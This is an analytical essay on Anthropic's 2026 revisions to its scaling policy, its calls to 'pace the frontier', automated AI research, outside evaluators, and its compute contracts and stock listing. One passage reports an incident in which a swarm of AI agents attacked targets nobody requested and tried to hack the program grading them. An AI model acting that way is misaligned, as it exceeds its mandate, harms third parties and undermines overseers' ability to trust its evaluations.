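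Under version 2.2, Anthropic also has to stop by default, unless it can adopt temporary measures that give the same level of protection. But it can now take a rival's safeguards into account. Anthropic must wait if the rival has equivalent safeguards. If the rival is about to cross the same threshold without them, Anthropic may lower its own requirements and continue, provided that it presses the US government to regulate.

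Under version 3.0, the answer depends on which threshold the model has crossed. If the model can dramatically accelerate AI research, Appendix A applies. Because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that the rival, and any other competitor in the same position, is containing the risk. Otherwise it can go ahead if it explains the risk in a report and gets the approvals described above. If the danger is biological and the model has not also crossed the AI research threshold, Appendix A contains no promise to delay, even if Anthropic has no close rival, though Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund point out that the text leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not manage even the safeguards in its own column.

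The big change for cases where a careless rival is close behind came in October 2024, when Anthropic allowed itself to continue instead of pausing. The 2026 rewrite made more difference for cases where the rival is far away or nobody knows how careful it is. Anthropic used to have to pause in those cases, and now it mostly doesn't.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company stopped while others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead, and he denied that the change was a U-turn.

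The company also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had expected clear thresholds but found itself in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This evidence was too weak to persuade governments to act, and the mood in Washington had turned against regulation. RAND itself considered the highest level of security in its scheme "currently not possible".

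Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so weakly that compliance was easy. It said it chose not to because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That choice counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and so has a large financial interest in the company, but his argument can be judged separately. He argues that the old policy gave the people assessing a model a reason to find that it had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could trigger ruinous costs or a pause. He also argues that there was never enough political will to slow AI down as much as safety required, and that a company that demands too much can damage its cause. In his view, voluntary commitments were always meant to lead to regulation,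 and he had written publicly about escape clauses for cases where others did not follow.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the change and ended up mildly in favour. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred its actual choice, to drop the promise and explain why. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would really pause, so dropping the promise seemed a smaller loss to them.

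Their objections are more damaging than their verdict suggests. They argued that governments could not easily have ignored a pause, and that a report in which Anthropic admits unacceptable risk but justifies a release will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without copying the new disclosures. Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain level of ability. With outside review so limited, they wrote, the company would be "grading its own homework". They added that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

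The collective-action argument is sound, but it shows only that a long pause by one company might do little good. To justify the change, Anthropic also needs to show that a company would lose its place at the frontier if it delayed by a few months. Anthropic was not facing this choice in February 2026 either. It wrote that the scenario it used to justify the change "has not yet arisen".

### Crossing the threshold

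The old promise was about to become more demanding. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a full argument that it had reduced the danger of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic had already begun to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, though, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

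Anthropic then revised the higher threshold twice. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of the AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024 into one. In version 3.1, of April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress itself, not the productivity of its researchers. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so models gain a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, they would gain 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

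In version 3.4 (July 8), Anthropic added a requirement that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much to research. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up the work but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a coherent aim, but the change raised the threshold as its models were approaching it.

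Some of the other changes made after February strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic made its threshold for new biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, not just help significantly, but the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, where before the harm had to be far worse. With version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 people. Version 3.4 was still in force in early December 2026.

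METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, disputed Anthropic's reading of the AI research threshold after examining part of the August Risk Report with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

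Five days later Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reached this conclusion from its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for later models. It had not observed the required speed-up in its current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably had not met the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

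Anthropic made the declaration early, based on a forecast, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's point about incentives. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold would have required security against theft by states. Critics can use the same fact to argue that Anthropic made the admission readily because it now had so few consequences.

On November 30 Anthropic did slow down, announcing that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to secure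 the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay might last longer if the work has not gone well enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

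Appendix A does not seem to have required the delay, since Anthropic has no clear lead if American rivals are only months apart, and Amodei presented the delay as a choice. It is consistent with a sentence the company had added in April, which says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Defenders can fairly say that Anthropic stopped for the kind of reason the old policy was meant to cover, without a rule requiring it. But the delay also weakens the case for removing the rule, because it shows that Anthropic can hold back alone for a while and expect to remain at the frontier.

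### A broken promise, or an amended policy?

Anthropic's formal defence is strong. The company had always called the RSP a living document, it changed the text through its own procedure, and it published its reasons. There is no public evidence that it trained or released a model in breach of the pause promise while the promise was in force. The policy also had effects in that time. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built filters that it might otherwise have built later or not at all, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

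One critic, who had pressed Anthropic employees about the earlier understanding on the frontier, recalls that they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Several said that, unlike the vague assurances of 2022, the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. By his account, they said the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but never that the policy applied only if competitors did the same. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him he said had been consistent throughout.

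Karnofsky has accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he argues that a new kind of policy should be expected to change drastically, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it. Other critics reply that people chose careers because of the promised pause, expecting Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned but not to remove the condition that gave the policy its purpose.

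A promise to pause is useful only if it still binds the company when pausing becomes expensive and the company wants to be released from it. Anthropic kept the power to release itself. The policy's wording allowed this, and anyone who read it closely, including the October 2024 footnote, could have seen that. But Anthropic had itself chosen the phrase "public commitment", and people who relied on its employees' explanations had reason to think that it meant more than a current plan.

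On the written record, Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause rather than breaking it. The new text requires less of the company on pausing and more on disclosure, and the change came while Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that it had reached a threshold that would have brought new duties. The company was far more open about the 2026 rewrite than about the earlier footnote, which had already removed most of the promise's force. But if the critic's account is accurate, the assurances that employees gave in conversation proved false, and the company left them uncorrected for more than two years. The commitments that remain in the policy are no harder to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

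## Calling for a slowdown while building self-improving AI

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and a little over three months later it began to argue that the whole industry should be able to pause together. It has since developed this idea into a programme it calls "pacing the frontier". Automated AI research is what it most wants the industry to slow down, yet over the same period it has told investors that it must automate AI research to keep up with its rivals.

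### The June appeal

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the case for a slowdown in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026. They called the last step towards recursive self-improvement "closing the loop": agents would become able to build and train models themselves, and Claude could then continuously improve Claude. They said that this had not happened and might never happen, but could come before most institutions were ready.

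Favaro and Clark drew their evidence largely from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. They also described a test in which each new Anthropic model has to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

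Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and had another copy of Claude judge the alternatives. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. This is hard to arrange because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo,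 and a company that cheated could take the lead. Favaro and Clark wrote that one laboratory could pause by itself immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion they thought was missing.

Anthropic asked for the option of a pause, promised research and meetings on how to make one possible, and described what it would probably do if one began. It said that a credible pause would need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but did not propose any. Fortune's Nolan (2026) reported the next day that the company was urging an industrywide pause, a stronger request than Anthropic had made.

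The timing made people suspicious. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) pointed out that the company had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had confidentially filed draft papers for its stock market listing. Clark told Axios that the company had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). He had been saying similar things before the filing. In May he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

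### What pacing would involve

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A GitHub copy of the signatory list from July 28 has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

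Amodei adopted the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that two things had changed his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic's own models had been in similar but less severe incidents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

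His definition of pacing does not include a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and divided the work into three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
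- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This requires the rest of the industry, and also governments, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without their support.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

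The steps need not happen in strict order, so American companies could start without China. In principle, this makes a slowdown easier to reach than the pause described in June, which depended on laboratories in several countries stopping together.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote there that a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. That does not strictly contradict the June statement, since one can want an option without wanting to use it. But it makes the June statement weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do, and it suggests that the company is asking for something milder than a pause.

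### The part Anthropic is doing alone

Anthropic began the first step within about a month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, it announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

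Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The bank supervisors Amodei used as a comparison have legal authority.

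METR's work this autumn partly supports both sides. METR was independent enough to publicly dispute Anthropic's reading of its own AI research threshold. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong, but readers may have to take their word for it, and the evaluators cannot stop a training run.

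### What investors read

Anthropic used the phrase "closing the loop" again in its October prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes closing the loop the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies have to warn investors about risks, so this warning is partly routine. The plan itself is less routine, because Anthropic's own researchers had described closing the loop in June as a possible route to losing control of AI.

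Anthropic could reply that it wants automated research with people in charge of it. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given how uncertain alignment is, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The qualifier "without human oversight" makes the two documents compatible. On this reading, Anthropic can let Claude do more and more of the research as long as people understand and control what it does.

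Human oversight also slows the work down. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. This may improve the code, as the company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But every such bottleneck gives a company in a race a commercial reason to take a person out of the process.

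*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an assessment by METR which suggests that the race has been speeding up. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible.

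Anthropic does not claim to be pacing itself already. In September, it published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

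On September 8, a few days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

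Coxon argued that Anthropic's safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not say that the work was fake, and he denied that the fears he described were a marketing stunt. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that safety was always a sales pitch, and better evidence that people who sincerely fear the technology can go on building it under competition.

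Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and may not be on course to find one. These views and the probability are his own, but he is well placed to know whether a plan exists.

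His reply makes the company's appeals for a slowdown easier to believe. Anthropic promised in its 2023 essay to sound the alarm if the problem looked unsolvable, and Hubinger's post and Amodei's essays amount to that kind of alarm. But the reply also makes the company's position harder to defend, because if nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, research that could bring it sooner needs a much stronger justification than research on models whose risks the company thinks it can contain.

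### Marketing, or an admission

The June figures could serve as both a warning and an advertisement, because the news that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code alarms safety researchers and attracts companies buying programming tools. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

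Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objected. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure the industry, but the phrase will also remind Anthropic's competitors that Anthropic has the advantage. Even so, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the proposal.

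The warnings now carry a legal risk. On November 12, a week before the listing, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Whatever the outcome, a company that only wanted publicity would now have good reason to warn less. On the day of the listing, protesters outside Anthropic's offices, where Coxon spoke, also pointed to the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct.

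### Wanting a joint slowdown while racing

A company can consistently want a joint pause and keep racing until it gets one. Governments that favour disarmament treaties usually keep their weapons until the other side signs. Suppose Anthropic would most like every leading developer to slow down, would next prefer that they all race, and would least like to slow down while the others go on. It will then race as long as it expects the others to race, and stop once it is confident that they have stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance game. To stop racing, each developer needs reliable information about what the others are doing, which is consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on verification.

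A company that mainly wanted its rivals to slow down while it kept going would have behaved the same way so far, calling for a joint slowdown and racing in the meantime. It would act differently from a sincere company only after rivals had verifiably slowed, and they have not.

Anthropic's argument against stopping unilaterally supports staying near the frontier, but it does not show that the company has to be first or go as fast as it can. Amodei concedes in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz's (2026) main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. Faster progress also leaves less time to negotiate. Favaro and Clark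 wrote that arms control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long", so a company that believes them should treat its own acceleration as harmful to its plan.

Anthropic's record on legislation is fairly good, which suggests that its appeal is not only for show. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators, which goes further than existing law in California and New York. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free in most areas to go beyond any federal law, and that compliance should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. An insincere company would be more likely to keep its demands vague, oppose laws that could hurt it, and favor a weak federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

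The company has been less forthcoming with information. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Speeding up other laboratories is a real safety concern, but a company guarding trade secrets would give the same reason.

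OpenAI took the first step toward a measure that could be used to set a speed limit. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did". Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

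Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and said loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains two of them. Companies held to a limit on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results and has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. These objections are sound, and a limit on loss alone would be easy to get around. But each company could adopt Pachocki's scheme on its own, so Anthropic could publish a limit for itself, with whatever extra measurements Kaplan thinks it needs, and challenge OpenAI to match it.

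## Compute contracts, revenue and the stock market listing

Anthropic could keep to a limit of that kind only if it could pay its bills while it waited. Many of those bills come from contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. By November 2026 these commitments came to about $900 billion, more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. After its stock market listing, the company had roughly $250 billion in cash and credit. That was enough to get through a pause of several months even if sales fell, but a pause of several years, with rivals taking its customers, could ruin it.

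### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic rents most of the machines that train and run Claude, and it has to reserve them long before it knows how much it will sell. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reviews each contract in the October prospectus. The four largest cloud contracts are below, with the Google figure updated from an amendment that Anthropic filed a week after the prospectus.

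| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
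| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As with Google and Amazon, though Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion. It owes that money whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity.

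The Amazon deal dates from April 2026 and covers up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to InterCapital. Companies measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Also in April, Anthropic agreed to take Google-designed chips from Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. InterCapital puts that deal at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts for Google and Broadcom together.

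The contract with SpaceXAI, a competitor, has grown fastest. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month, for a total of up to $45 billion. By October the maximum total had almost tripled, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing, and as much as $750 billion when leases on chips and other equipment are included. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one such lease arrangement, a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

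In late October, before Anthropic had filled in the figure in its prospectus, Mowshowitz estimated the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion, which was about a tenth too low. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the money is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

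EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total belonged to arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier could end, or that depended on conditions not yet met. The total also left out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements that fix no dollar amount. Anthropic's critics and defenders can therefore draw totals from the same document that range from about $682 billion, counting only firm obligations, to almost $1.1 trillion, counting everything.

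### Revenue against forecasts

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly figures from the amended filing. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
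| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, thirteen times as much as a year earlier, which implies about $2.6 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The $10 billion that Your AI Reference (2026) gives for the whole of 2025 cannot be right, because Anthropic would have had to take in more than $7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and then much less in the first quarter of 2026. The figure is probably an annualised rate, one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

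Anthropic beat the second-quarter forecast it gave investors in the spring. According to Augment, revenue was $11.6 billion against a projected $10.9 billion, and operating profit was $974 million against a projected $559 million.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had also set aside $2.0 billion, not yet paid in cash, to match its employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) noted that Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past. A company can therefore also lose money by committing to too little capacity, which is a fair commercial reason for signing long contracts.

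About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months was an accounting charge on financing agreements, mostly loans that convert into shares and that became more valuable as Anthropic did. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of how the business performed. Mowshowitz calculated that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

### The money raised in 2026

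Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation in its Series H round, which closed in late May. Its investors also include Gulf state funds. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the securities regulator, and published the document on October 26.

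Demand for the shares was strong. On November 17, Anthropic still expected a price between $70 and $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that the company had settled on $83. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Under the terms in the amendment, Anthropic was selling about 97% of the shares on offer, so nearly all the proceeds went to the company rather than to early investors.

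*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. The listing and the accompanying $26 billion private placement bring that to about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and anything the company has spent since.

### Twelve years of revenue

Critics can make the commitments look overwhelming by dividing them by annualized revenue. The first reported third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, comes to $67.2 billion a year, and Mowshowitz's figure of $800 billion in commitments is 11.9 times that. In the final figures, commitments are $900.9 billion and annualized revenue is $67.8 billion, which raises the ratio to 13.3.

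This comparison is between nearly two decades of payments and a single year's income. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about another $381 billion between then and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The remaining roughly $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, or only about $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will presumably have signed more contracts by then.

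The first year's payments alone exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic cannot cover them from sales unless its revenue grows. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it 55% of revenue, according to Zinner, down from about twice its revenue a year earlier. If payments reach $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $213 billion to keep that share at 55%, roughly three times the present rate.

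That is quite possible. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would get there in nine months, and at 15% a quarter it would take about two years. But growth has already slowed sharply, and Anthropic told investors it expected growth to slow further over time. It also wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that too little computing capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. To limit the danger, he said, the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought might happen. Outsiders cannot check the forecast, but given the payment schedule, even this cautious scenario must include a lot of growth or rely on the cash the company has raised.

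### What a pause would cost

If Anthropic stopped training and releasing new models but kept selling its existing ones, most of its costs would continue. It would still owe minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, rent on leased chips, and staff salaries. The exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, which costs about $37 billion a year. Anthropic could give notice in early 2027 and stop paying by the middle of that year.

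Anthropic's revenue would erode as rivals released better models rather than disappear at once, since customers would still have Claude. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But the company has promised to pay for computers well into the 2030s.

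Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic went through a rough patch in the third quarter, when people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's were impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%. This suggests that a company can fall behind for a few months without its customers quickly leaving, though it is only one quarter, the market was growing quickly for everyone, and Anthropic was still releasing models.

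A rough calculation of the effect of a six-month pause assumes that revenue stays flat at $34 billion for the half-year, compute payments are half of the $70.7 billion due over the year, and other costs stay at about $8 billion, as in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would then be short by about $9 billion, or about $21 billion if revenue fell by a third. Both sums are large, but the company has more than ten times as much available. Two years of flat revenue would leave a gap of roughly $84 billion, which it could also survive on paper. If revenue halved over those two years, the gap would be about $150 billion and the money would soon run out.

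These figures leave out how lenders and suppliers would respond. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by 2030, but Zinner reports that access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and that Google can defer the money if revenue misses the targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Mills also notes a warning in the prospectus that missing some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, forcing it to repay debt early and possibly lose access to the machines. A pause long enough to reduce sales would therefore also make it harder for Anthropic to borrow when it needed to.

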